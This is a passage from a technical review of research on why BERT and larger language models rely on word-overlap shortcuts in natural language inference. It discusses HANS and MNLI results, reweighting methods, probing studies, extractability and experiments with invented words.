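Training BERT on MNLI together with the related datasets (SNLI, Quora Question Pairs and PAWS) improved it almost only on the overlap group, where most of MNLI's counterexamples belong. This fits the idea that a model learns from the few counterexamples in its training data. Tu and colleagues explain RoBERTa's results the same way, but its advantage over BERT was about as large on subsequences (11 points) as on overlap (13 points), although MNLI contains very few counterexamples specific to subsequences. RoBERTa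 may need fewer examples of each kind, or it may apply what it learns from one kind to another. The second would be a modest form of the extrapolation that Tu and colleagues doubt.

### Giving unusual pairs more weight

A researcher can give the rare pairs more influence on BERT's training. One method uses *forgettable examples*, which are training pairs that a simple model never learns, or learns and later gets wrong. Rajaee and colleagues used a model that ignores word order to find about 66,000 such pairs, a sixth of MNLI. They fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, then continued on those pairs alone.

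Another method, *product of experts*, trains the main model alongside a weak one that tends to rely on shortcuts. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the results to add up to 1, and trains the main model on the errors of this combined prediction:

combined prediction = softmax(log *p*(weak) + log *p*(main))

Suppose there are two labels, and the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 while the main model gives it 0.5. The combined prediction is then 0.9 for "entailment". If that label is correct, the error is only 0.1, so training changes the main model little. If the pair is a counterexample, the error is 0.9 and training changes the main model nine times as much. Only the main model is used at test time.

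Rajaee and colleagues report these averages for BERT-base over three runs.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 epochs | 84.2% | 98.5% | 29.3% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary, 20 epochs | 83.4% | 99.0% | 32.6% | 65.8% |
| Extra training on forgettable examples | 82.7% | 91.8% | 55.9% | 73.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.0% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 66.9% |

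Forgettable examples gave the best overall result, adding 10 points on HANS, slightly more than the 8 from the mixture of inversions and passives. Product of experts did better on non-entailed pairs but lost 27 points on entailed ones and 4 on MNLI. Its net gain on HANS was 3 points, less than the 5 that 1,215 inversions added to a lower baseline. The weighting method therefore matters, and not every method works. When Bhargava and colleagues tried to remove from BERT's output whatever a simple model could also extract, accuracy fell to 56.3% on MNLI and 50.6% on HANS.

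### Do forgettable examples work because they include counterexamples?

The forgettable examples contain a larger share of counterexamples than MNLI does, but Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend mainly on counterexamples. When they removed the 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap from the second stage of training, BERT's accuracy on HANS fell only from 73.8% to 71.7%. Removing all 6,350 non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap gave 72.3%. Their conclusion is contrary to what the removal experiment by Tu and colleagues would suggest.

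The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem. BERT had already trained on every counterexample in the first stage, so Rajaee and colleagues removed only the repeated exposure. Overall accuracy also understates the loss. Removing the 782 pairs lowered BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 55.9% to 50.3%, a loss of about a fifth of the method's gain. For RoBERTa-base, removing the 6,350 pairs lowered it from 69.7% to 60.8%, a loss of about two fifths of the gain.

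Even so, most of the improvement remained, and pairs with lower overlap must have produced it. They may simply have made BERT less confident that shared words mean entailment. Similarly, Lu and Datta found that shared words contributed much less to "entailment" in BERT after extra training on hard examples.

Results from Bhargava and colleagues also suggest that the typical pairs in MNLI strengthen the heuristic. They trained RoBERTa-large first on some easy pairs and then on pairs for which the model had little confidence in the correct label. Trained on about 25% of MNLI, the model did well on both MNLI and HANS. After they added another 13%, it lost its accuracy on HANS. They could not find a similar selection for BERT-base.

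### Shortcuts found automatically

Product of experts needs a weak model that captures the right shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), Ravuru and Srivastava searched for shortcuts automatically by having OpenAI's GPT-4o propose surface patterns and write each one as a short program. They kept ten patterns that were statistically associated with a label in MNLI, including three forms of word overlap. They then had GPT-4o remove a pattern from sentences without changing the correct label, and measured how BERT's answers changed. Removing overlap lowered the probability BERT gave to "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points. This confirms that BERT uses overlap on ordinary MNLI sentences, not only on the artificial ones in HANS.

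They then trained BERT-base with a product of experts whose weak model had access only to the patterns. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3% for overlap, from 1.4% to 15.3% for subsequences and from 5.3% to 29.0% for constituents. Accuracy on the whole of HANS rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points.

The 45-point gain on overlap pairs is very uncertain. It is the difference between two averages of three runs each, with standard deviations of 9.8 points before and 18.9 after. A standard calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for the gain at roughly 6 to 84 points. The low baseline also makes the gain look larger, since BERT-base averages 28% on these pairs after three epochs of ordinary training. RoBERTa-base, which scored 80.5% without the method, gained 8 points.

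### What kind of data gap this is

The data-gap explanation is more plausible in a weak form, in which MNLI contains some of the evidence a model needs to reject the heuristics, but so little that BERT-base still relies on overlap after ordinary training. RoBERTa-large is evidence against the strong form, that MNLI lacks what a model needs, because it reaches about 80% on HANS after training on the same pairs as BERT. On the weaker view, longer training, reweighting and added inversions all work by increasing the influence of counterexamples, and removing high-overlap pairs reduces it.

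Under the weaker version, the size of the gap depends on the model. The counterexamples in MNLI seem to be nearly enough for RoBERTa-large and far too few for BERT-medium. We could call BERT-medium's shortfall a gap in the data, since more counterexamples might close it, or a limit of the model, since a better model would not need them. Liu and colleagues' distinction between the two works best for an extreme case like DA. For BERT, the question is mostly how many examples it needs.

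Inversions may still be a good remedy. The forgettable-example method used 66,000 pairs for its extra training, while augmentation added at most 1,215 inversions. Inversions may also supply a kind of pair that MNLI hardly contains, one in which word order alone determines the label. If so, the two methods might work better together than separately.

### The reverse bias at low overlap

HANS tests only pairs with full overlap. To study pairs with less overlap, Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and sorted SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise.

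| Overlap | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

BERT's usual bias towards "entailment" almost disappears when the hypothesis contains a word that is not in the premise. As overlap falls further, BERT increasingly answers "non-entailment", which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. Longer training, training on forgettable examples and product of experts did not noticeably reduce it, although product of experts does affect results on HANS.

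Part of the pattern may reflect difficulty rather than bias. When a premise and hypothesis share few words, recognising entailment requires knowing what the words mean, as with "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside". A non-entailed hypothesis that shares few words with its premise is often about something else, such as a woman cooking dinner when the premise describes her gardening. Entailed pairs with few shared words could therefore be harder for BERT, and non-entailed ones easier, even if it doesn't use overlap as a cue. SNLI also contains some wrong labels, which Rajaee and colleagues acknowledge are more common among unusual pairs.

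Bhargava and colleagues added misspellings to training pairs that were hard for BERT-base, which reduced the number of exact matches between premise and hypothesis. Accuracy on entailed pairs rose by 18 to 36 points, depending on the type of misspelling, and accuracy on contradictory pairs fell by 10 to 29 points. If lower overlap favoured "non-entailment", accuracy on entailed pairs should have fallen.

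The sharp change just below full overlap may help explain why passive hypotheses had so little effect in the experiments by Min and colleagues. These hypotheses contain a word or two that the premise lacks, and BERT already gets most non-entailed pairs with near-full overlap right, at least in SNLI.

Rajaee and colleagues also looked for the origin of the bias. They first had BERT, without fine-tuning, fill a gap between premise and hypothesis with "yes", "maybe" or "no". It scored 57.5% on entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% on non-entailed ones, so it showed almost no bias. However, it scored only 42.0% on MNLI, so it may have been too inaccurate for a bias to show. After fine-tuning with a sample size of just 32, it scored 98.3% on entailed HANS pairs and 3.3% on non-entailed ones.

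McCoy and colleagues found that pairs with full overlap make up only about 0.6% of MNLI, so a sample this small would often contain none. BERT must then have learned the heuristic from the general tendency of entailed pairs to share more words, and extended it to full overlap. This suggests that the shortage of counterexamples better explains why BERT keeps the heuristic than why it adopts it. Balancing the samples by overlap reduced the bias but did not remove it. With a sample size of 64, for example, BERT scored 69.8% on entailed pairs and 35.1% on non-entailed ones.

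### One hundred runs on the same data

BERT can rely on overlap to very different degrees across runs that use the same model, data and training program. In the 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues, every BERT scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on subject–object swaps and from 5% to 55% on all non-entailed overlap pairs.

The runs also agreed closely on individual MNLI pairs, with two runs giving the same label to 93.1% of them on average. Of the 9,815 test pairs, all 100 runs were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526. MNLI accuracy is therefore almost no help in predicting how a particular BERT will do on HANS.

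All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained BERT, so differences in grammatical knowledge from pre-training cannot explain the range. Every run had, or could have learned, what BERT needed to get two thirds of the swaps right, but only some runs used it. This fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis, and it also suggests that training on MNLI does little to determine whether a model relies on word order or overlap.

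McCoy and colleagues think that the variation reflects the shape of the loss surface, which gives the training error for each possible setting of the model's parameters. Training moves downhill on this surface and may stop in any of several low regions, or basins, that are equally good for MNLI. They did not test this, but later work supports it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the 100 models fall into separate basins. Grouping the models by basin gave essentially the same division as grouping them by their scores on the overlap pairs.

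Brown and colleagues then took the ten models with the best overlap scores and the ten with the worst, and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another to find where in the network the two groups differ. If the join came in the first three quarters of the network, the combined model did almost as well on MNLI as the originals. With later joins, accuracy fell significantly when the two parts came from different groups but hardly at all when they came from the same group. The models seem to process sentences in much the same way at first and to differ mainly in how the last layers use the result. A missed connection would be expected in those last layers, although the test used MNLI sentences and did not check for grammatical information directly. Even the better group was unreliable, scoring at most 55% on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

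### How far to trust averages of five or fifteen runs

The standard deviations from the 100 baseline runs show how much the averages of five or 15 runs that Min and colleagues reported could vary by chance. For an average of *n* runs, the approximate 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × standard deviation / √*n*

| Non-entailed pairs | Standard deviation of single runs | Margin, 5 runs | Margin, 15 runs |
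|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap pairs | 12 points | ±11 points | ±6 points |
| Subject–object swaps | 17 points | ±15 points | ±9 points |
| Prepositional phrases | 18 points | ±16 points | ±9 points |
| Relative clauses | 14 points | ±12 points | ±7 points |

The main result, a gain of 45 points on the overlap pairs from 1,215 inversions, is many times the margin of error for 15 runs. Even the gain of 18 points from 101 inversions is too large to be chance.

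The evidence that one kind of augmentation works better than another is much weaker. On the overlap pairs, two averages of five runs have to differ by about 15 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the ten-point lead of passives over inversions with the original MNLI premises is not good evidence that passives were better. The mixture's small lead on the whole of HANS could also be due to chance, since BERT's overall scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points in the runs by Tu and colleagues.

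These margins assume that added examples leave the variation between runs unchanged, which may not be true. If runs fall into separate basins, an average also depends on how many happen to end up in each. For example, if half of all runs would end up in the better basin, at least four runs in a set of five would still end up in the same basin 37.5% of the time, and their average could be well above or below the true one. Without individual scores, an average of 50% could mean either that every run scored about 50% or that half the runs did very well and half very badly.

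On subject–object swaps, adding a few hundred examples was enough to bring every run to nearly the same result. With 405 or 1,215 added inversions, the published average over 15 runs was 100% to the nearest point, so every run must have scored above 92%. This result, though for only one construction, is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that training sets covering more grammatical constructions would make a run less likely to settle on a solution that ignores some of them.

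## Whether the model already holds the syntactic information

Min and colleagues' two hypotheses differ on what BERT contains before it trains on any inference data. HANS scores are only indirect evidence, because they reflect both what BERT learned in pre-training and what it learned from MNLI. More direct tests, which examine pre-trained models without using inference, show that BERT holds a good deal of information about subjects and objects. This information may be harder for BERT to use than surface features such as shared words.

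### Choosing the right verb form

An English verb agrees with its subject, so a model that picks the right form must have some information about which noun is the subject. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, hid the verb in each test sentence and checked whether BERT scored the correct form higher than the incorrect one. He did no further training, so BERT's success must come from pre-training. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The human scores come from an earlier study that used a somewhat different procedure.

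| Test sentences | BERT-base | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences with one to four distracting nouns | 96–97% | – |
| Nonsense sentences | 83% | – |
| Constructed: simple | 100% | 96% |
| Constructed: prepositional phrase before the verb | 85% | 85% |
| Constructed: subject relative clause before the verb | 84% | 88% |
| Constructed: object relative clause before the verb | 89% | 85% |

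A distracting noun stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

The constructed sentences resemble some in HANS. To choose "dance" in "The senators near the lawyer dance", BERT has to connect the verb to the senators, not the lawyer, and it got 85% of such sentences right. But after training on MNLI, it averaged only 12% on HANS pairs such as "The senator near the lawyer danced" with "The lawyer danced". For relative clauses, the corresponding scores were 84% and 7%. The Missed Connection Hypothesis predicts this pattern.

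However, if BERT had this information ready to use, training on inversions should have helped with these pairs too, but it raised accuracy only to 23% and 13%. The inverted pairs show that noun order matters but not that an unbroken string of words can mislead, which may be why BERT did not use the information here.

Goldberg's scores may also overstate what BERT knows. Of the 383 pairs of nonsense sentences, 311 had no distracting noun, so the 83% is weak evidence about difficult cases. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) examined such cases more closely. According to the summary of its results in Wilson, Petty and Frank's *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023), BERT failed on nonsense sentences with more complex structures even when there was only one distracting noun. *Does BERT agree?* (2019), which covered many languages, found only a slight decline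 as distance and the number of distracting nouns increased.

*Open Sesame* (2019) measured how clearly BERT's attention distinguishes a verb's subject from other nouns. On its scale, a perfect score is 0 and evenly spread attention scores 1. BERT's averages were closer to 1, though they varied with sentence structure.

### What probes find

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to find out whether those states contain a particular kind of information. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, used probes to look for grammatical information in BERT and three other models. For the roles in a sentence like "Mary pushed John", the procedure was as follows:

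1. Run the sentence through BERT without changing BERT's parameters, and keep the vector (a list of numbers) that it produces for each word.
2. Give the probe only the vectors for the verb and for one phrase, such as "pushed" and "Mary".
3. Train the probe on labelled sentences to say which role the phrase has, here the one who pushes.
4. Test the probe on new sentences, and compare it with a probe trained on vectors that represent each word without its context.

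The probe is not given the rest of the sentence, so any advantage over the comparison probe must come from what BERT has added to the vectors. The scores are F1, which combines the share of true labels the probe finds with the share of its predictions that are correct.

| What the probe predicts | Words without context | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Main roles, such as who pushes and who is pushed | 74.9 | 93.6 |
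| Grammatical relations, such as subject and object | 80.1 | 95.1 |

BERT's vectors clearly carry information about roles. But the scores of 75 and 80 without any context show that, in ordinary text, a probe can often infer roles from the words themselves. Nearby words also help a great deal. When Tenney and colleagues let a probe combine context-free vectors from two words on either side, it reached 80–90% of the performance of ELMo, an earlier model, on both tasks. They did not run this comparison for BERT. HANS removes the clues in the words themselves, because all its nouns are equally plausible in every role.

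Even a perfect probe would not show that BERT uses the syntactic information to predict entailment. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs all started from the same pre-trained model, so a probe of that model would give the same result for each, even though their performance on subject–object swaps varied widely.

The probe is also trained on labelled examples of the property it tests for, so it may learn to piece together roles from scattered clues that BERT would never combine while training on MNLI. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) notes that probing as usually defined can give paradoxical results, and proposes measuring a model's inductive bias instead, or the kinds of solution it tends to learn.

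### Roles count for little in the overall representation

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared whole sentences without training a probe. They started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and measured how close the model's representation of each one was to its representations of two others:

- "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning but a different structure.
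- "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same structure but the opposite roles.

The sentence with opposite roles was closer in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. People who rated the similarity of the same pairs gave the opposite result. The models had no training after word prediction, so the models' result cannot come from training on MNLI.

This comparison shows which differences affect a representation most, but not all the differences it contains. It also favors the sentence with opposite roles, which has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". Denning and colleagues therefore looked for the roles directly, using sentences about giving in 12 forms, including passives and clefts. They trained classifiers on pairs of sentences in ten of the forms and tested them on the other two. They found little sign of the roles in the models' hidden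 units, but some of BERT's attention heads reliably distinguished the roles whatever the form of the sentence.

Differences between the tests may explain why the result for hidden units was weak while Tenney and colleagues' scores were high. Tenney and colleagues used a more flexible probe, told it which verb and phrase to look at, and took their sentences from ordinary text. Denning and colleagues used a single vector for the whole sentence and a linear classifier. BERT may well hold the information in a form that only the first method can find.

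### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, try to explain why models do not use grammatical information that probes can detect in them. They propose that whether a model relies on a shortcut or the correct feature depends on how easily it can extract each one and on how much evidence against the shortcut the training data contain.

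They call the feature that always determines the label the target feature, *t*, and the shortcut the spurious feature, *s*. For HANS, *s* would be word overlap and *t* would be whether the premise really entails the hypothesis. An example can have both features, neither, only *s* or only *t*. An *s*-only example is a counterexample, such as "The lawyer saw the actor" with "The actor saw the lawyer". The evidence against the shortcut is:

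*s*-only rate = number of *s*-only examples / number of training examples

To measure extractability, they use minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the sentences. They divide the examples into blocks, train a classifier on the earlier blocks and use it to predict the labels in the next one:

MDL = Σ −log₂ *p*(correct label)

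The sum runs over all the examples, and *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label before training on that block. A label costs 1 bit if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.014 bits at 0.99. A model that learns a feature quickly soon makes confident, correct predictions, so a low MDL means that the feature is easy to extract. The measure of interest compares the two features:

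relative extractability of the target = MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*)

A value above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the shortcut. Unlike Tenney and colleagues, Lovering and colleagues let all the model's parameters change when measuring MDL. Their measure therefore reflects how readily fine-tuning picks up a feature, which is closer to the question about BERT and HANS.

### Experiments with numbers and sentences

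Lovering and colleagues first trained a small neural network on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. They varied the target and replaced between 0% and 50% of the 200,000 training examples with counterexamples.

When the target was the presence of the number 1, it was about as easy to extract as the shortcut (a ratio of about 1.3), and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples were counterexamples. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the ratio was only 0.001, and the network kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

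They then fine-tuned pre-trained models to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. The targets were three rules of grammar: subject–verb agreement, where words like "ever" may appear, and where a sentence may have a gap, as after "recognized" in "I know what you recognized". The shortcuts included sentence length, tense and particular words. One shortcut for agreement was that the noun just before the verb is singular:

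| Sentence | Target: verb agrees with subject | Shortcut: singular noun before verb |
|---|---|---|
| The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | Yes | Yes |
| The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. | No | Yes |

The researchers tested 20 combinations of target and shortcut, each with 2,000 initial training examples. For each combination, they found the lowest *s*-only rate at which the model scored above 0.99. Spearman's rank correlation between these rates and the extractability ratios would be −1 if a higher ratio always went with a lower rate. It was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was much easier to extract than the shortcut, the models learned the rule without any counterexamples.

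The correlations support the account, but they depend heavily on variation in the shortcuts' MDL. For BERT, the targets' MDL ranged only from 93 to 443 bits, while the shortcuts' ranged from 12 to 3,421. The shortcut's MDL alone predicted the required rate almost as well as the ratio did, with correlations of −0.71 for BERT and −0.73 for RoBERTa. The experiments are therefore better evidence that easy shortcuts are hard to dislodge than that grammatical features need fewer examples when they are easier to extract. The second claim matters more for comparing constructions in HANS. Lovering and colleagues also note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal, and suggest testing this by training a model on another task, such as parsing, to make a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning.

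### From a choice to a matter of degree

On this account, each combination of model, target and shortcut requires a certain amount of evidence. A data gap means that the training set has less than this amount. A model limit is the extreme case, in which no realistic amount would be enough. No amount at all would be enough for DA, which has no access to word order, whereas BERT needs fairly little to overcome its difficulty with swaps. The Missed Connection Hypothesis then becomes the more precise claim that BERT can extract the roles of the nouns but can extract word overlap more easily.

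So few inversions made such a difference partly because MNLI has few pairs in which every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted only 2,419, of which 11% are counterexamples to the heuristic that the premise entails such a hypothesis. If each inversion counts as one more counterexample, 405 inversions raise the share to 24% and 1,215 raise it to 41%. These percentages are not directly comparable to the rates in Lovering and colleagues' experiments, where the shortcut was present in at least half of the training examples.

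Extractability could also explain why RoBERTa does better than BERT on HANS after training on the same MNLI pairs. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on data that fit a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well, to see which rule each model adopted. It concludes that pre-training can teach a preference for grammatical rules, but only with abundant data, and that models learn to represent grammatical features before they learn to prefer them. RoBERTa-base was pre-trained on far more text than BERT-base, so it may have developed a stronger preference for them.

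Extractability is a property of the pre-trained model, so it cannot explain why some of McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs did so much better on HANS than others. Lovering and colleagues also did not measure it for inference or for any HANS construction. Passives might need more examples than swaps because their roles are harder to extract, but this requires a separate measurement of extractability. Without one, the explanation is circular, because the only evidence that the roles are hard to extract is that BERT fails on passives.

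### Passives with invented nouns

Passives are a useful test because BERT still failed on them after inversion training. Min and colleagues suspect that BERT represents passives poorly. They predict that, if so, pre-trained BERT should also struggle with passives when filling in missing words.

Wilson and colleagues' first experiment counts against this prediction. They added two invented nouns to BERT's vocabulary, "thax" for something people spray or load and "gorx" for the place where it goes. They trained only the vectors for these nouns, using 12 simple sentences such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door". Then they hid the nouns in sentences with 78 other structures and checked whether BERT gave the right noun a higher probability in each position.

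BERT was right 89.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Excluding questions, clefts and similar structures, it was right on 93.9% of sentences whose subject had moved from another position, as in passives, and 93.2% of sentences without such movement. BERT therefore has no general difficulty with passives of familiar verbs.

But BERT may not need a general link between active and passive sentences to do this. Wilson and colleagues found that the vector for "thax" had become similar to those of words like "paint", and the vector for "gorx" similar to those of words for countable objects. During pre-training, BERT could have learned which kinds of noun fit each position in sentences with "spray", separately for actives and passives. That knowledge would not help on HANS, where nouns like "judge" and "actor" fit equally well as the subject or object of "see".

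### Passives with an invented verb

Wilson and colleagues' second experiment removes this way of succeeding. They invented a verb, "blork", and chose six nouns to be its subjects and six to be its objects. Before training, BERT had no clear preference for which nouns went in which role. They then trained it on 288 active sentences of the form "The … has always blorked the …" and tested whether it gave each noun a higher probability in the right position than in the wrong one.

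The experiment also included RoBERTa and five models built like BERT but pre-trained from different random starting points. In the table, "doer" means the one who blorks, and the sentences are only examples. The scores count only nouns that the model had learned to place correctly in the training sentences.

| Sentence type | Example | BERT | RoBERTa | Five other BERTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, doer first | The player blorked the clock. | 75.5% | 66.7% | 64–80% |
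| Active, doer second | Which clock has the player blorked? | 54.2% | 53.6% | 50–65% |
| Passive, doer first | Which player was the clock blorked by? | 54.4% | 44.8% | 41–53% |
| Passive, doer second | The clock was blorked by the player. | 55.7% | 39.5% | 21–44% |

The models did well only when the sentence kept the doer-verb-object order of the training examples. On ordinary passives, all except BERT scored well below 50%, which means they tended to put the nouns in the same order as in active sentences. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by linear order. A similar word-order rule could explain part of BERT's behaviour on HANS after inversion training, when its balanced accuracy on passives was also below chance.

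Wilson and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the results on passives. Some English verbs have no passive, such as "cost" in "The tickets cost five dollars". The models saw "blork" only in active sentences during this training, so they may have treated it as one of these verbs. When tested on "cost", the original models showed the same order-based pattern. But this cannot explain the weak results for active questions like "Which clock has the player blorked?", since even verbs without a passive allow them. The paper also has no human comparison, only a thought experiment about people learning a new verb from a video game.

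Together, the two experiments support a narrower claim than the one Min and colleagues make. BERT represents passives well enough to predict suitable nouns for familiar verbs, but it shows little sign of a general rule that the object of an active sentence becomes the subject of a passive one. HANS uses familiar verbs, as in the first experiment, but its nouns don't indicate their roles, as in the second. BERT can still learn the passives in HANS, since McCoy and colleagues got perfect scores after training it on both entailed and non-entailed examples. It probably needs examples of passives, not just examples showing that word order matters.

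### Amplifying attention heads

Changing a model's internal states can show whether a component affects the model's answers, which a probe cannot do. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* used activation patching, a method of this kind. The researchers ran a model on two nearly identical sentence openings, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there, while the second needs an object such as "her". They copied one component's output from one run into the other and measured how much the next-word prediction changed.

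In Pythia 1B, a small open language model, the same three attention heads had large effects across seven constructions of this type, including questions, relative clauses and clefts. Amplifying these heads improved or maintained the model's accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with such gaps. The researchers found a similar shared mechanism in Gemma 3 1B and tested on HANS whether amplifying its heads would also improve inference. They prompted the model with worked examples and did not fine-tune it.

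The strongest amplification, by a factor of 1.5, raised accuracy only from 52.3% in the unchanged model to 54.9%. A factor of 1.2 gave 53.5%. This steady rise suggests that the heads do influence the answers, but each setting had only one run. The study gives only overall accuracy, so the gain could come from the model changing how often it answers "entailment" rather than from better use of grammar. The researchers also did not amplify other heads on HANS as a control, and doing so might have had the same effect.

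Scores for each construction would be more informative. Six of the 30 HANS subcases contain a relative clause, the construction most closely related to what these heads do. If the whole gain came from those six, accuracy on them would have risen by about 13 points, which would be good evidence that the model had information about sentence structure that it was not fully using. A gain spread evenly over all 30 would suggest a more general change in the model's answers, since most of the other subcases do not involve this kind of gap.

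## The same heuristics in larger language models, fine-tuned or prompted

Most experiments with added examples fine-tuned BERT-base. Newer models are far larger and generate text, so researchers can also prompt them to do natural language inference with a few examples or none. Most of the newer models with published HANS scores still make more errors on non-entailed pairs than on entailed ones, though the difference is often much smaller than BERT's.

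### Fine-tuning on 128 or 1,000 pairs

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned open models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on only 128 MNLI pairs. They took the answers from the models' ordinary word predictions, so they didn't need to add an output layer. The table gives the average and spread over three runs.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS |
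|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 2.7 billion | 81.6% ± 5.9 | 51.7% ± 2.9 |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 84.7% ± 6.7 | 55.5% ± 7.8 |
| OPT | 13 billion | 87.3% ± 5.6 | 57.0% ± 7.3 |
| OPT | 30 billion | 89.0% ± 5.9 | 59.3% ± 6.2 |
| OLMo2 | 7 billion | 75.1% ± 1.9 | 52.7% ± 2.2 |
| OLMo2 | 13 billion | 61.2% ± 1.5 | 51.3% ± 2.5 |
| OLMo2 | 32 billion | 87.4% ± 12.0 | 61.5% ± 7.4 |

Guessing would give 50% on both tests here, so the MNLI scores are not comparable with BERT's 84%, which was measured with three labels. On HANS, BERT-base averaged 57% after training on all of MNLI. OLMo2 32B did only a little better with almost 300 times as many parameters, but it had about 1/3,000 as many training pairs. At the rate that counterexamples to the overlap heuristic occur in MNLI, fewer than one in ten samples of 128 pairs would contain any. The larger models' above-chance accuracy must therefore have come mostly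 from pre-training.

Gao and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 MNLI pairs, correctly classified 99.2% of the entailed pairs in HANS and 45.1% of the non-entailed pairs. Llama 3.1 8B had similar results. BERT-base averaged about 15% on the non-entailed pairs, so the larger models have the same bias in a weaker form.

### Describing the heuristic during training

Gao and colleagues also tried a remedy that adds no counterexamples. They wrote one instruction telling the model to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to infer entailment from shared words, subsequences or constituents. A second instruction recommended those very shortcuts. The model trained on each MNLI pair in three versions: alone, after the good instruction and after the bad one. The quantity that training minimises is:

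loss = *L*(pair alone) + λ × [*L*(good instruction) − γ × *L*(bad instruction)]

Here *L* is the error on the correct label, and λ and γ weight the added terms. Because of the minus sign, training makes the correct label less likely after the bad instruction. Gao and colleagues set γ to 0.1 to keep this effect small. The HANS test contained neither instruction.

| Model | Training | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | All of HANS |
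|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 99.9% | 39.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Good instruction only | 98.9% | 42.3% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both instructions | 98.7% | 47.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 99.2% | 45.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Good instruction only | 99.5% | 43.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Both instructions | 99.0% | 50.3% | 74.7% |

With both instructions, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose by 8.3 points for Llama and 5.2 for Qwen, and accuracy on entailed pairs barely fell. The instructions contain no examples of inverted sentences or passives, so the models must already have had the grammatical knowledge they used to get more pairs right, as the Missed Connection Hypothesis would predict. The effect is modest, though, and the models still got about half of the non-entailed pairs wrong. The method also requires someone to know the shortcut in advance,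 and here the instructions named the three heuristics that HANS tests.

### Inoculation in reverse

The training data can also make a larger model rely on overlap more. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, asked whether training on pairs written by a language model would do this. They expected synthetic pairs to be less varied than human ones and to repeat the heuristic more often. The experiment had four steps:

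1. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a classifier on between 5,000 and 391,722 MNLI pairs, and kept one version with no MNLI training, for six starting models in all.
2. They fine-tuned another copy of Llama-2-7B to write MNLI-style pairs for a given label. It produced 1.8 million, and they did not check whether the labels were right.
3. They trained each starting model further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs. These came from MNLI, from a random sample of the synthetic pairs, or from a deliberately biased sample of them.
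4. They tested the results on MNLI, on all of HANS and on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

In the biased sample, every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. The next table applies the overlap rates that Zhang and Pavlick report to their largest sets, which had 24,360 pairs with each label. The figures for the first two sets are therefore estimates.

| Further training data | Entailed pairs with full overlap | Other pairs with full overlap |
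|---|---|---|
| MNLI | About 400 | About 45 |
| Random synthetic | About 940 | About 90 |
| Biased synthetic | 24,360 | 0 |

The ordinary synthetic data did not have the effect that Zhang and Pavlick expected. Only the model that had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs lost accuracy on HANS while gaining it on MNLI. The model trained on all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but not steadily as the amount of synthetic data grew. In most settings, further training on real MNLI pairs helped HANS accuracy more, or harmed it less, than training on synthetic ones.

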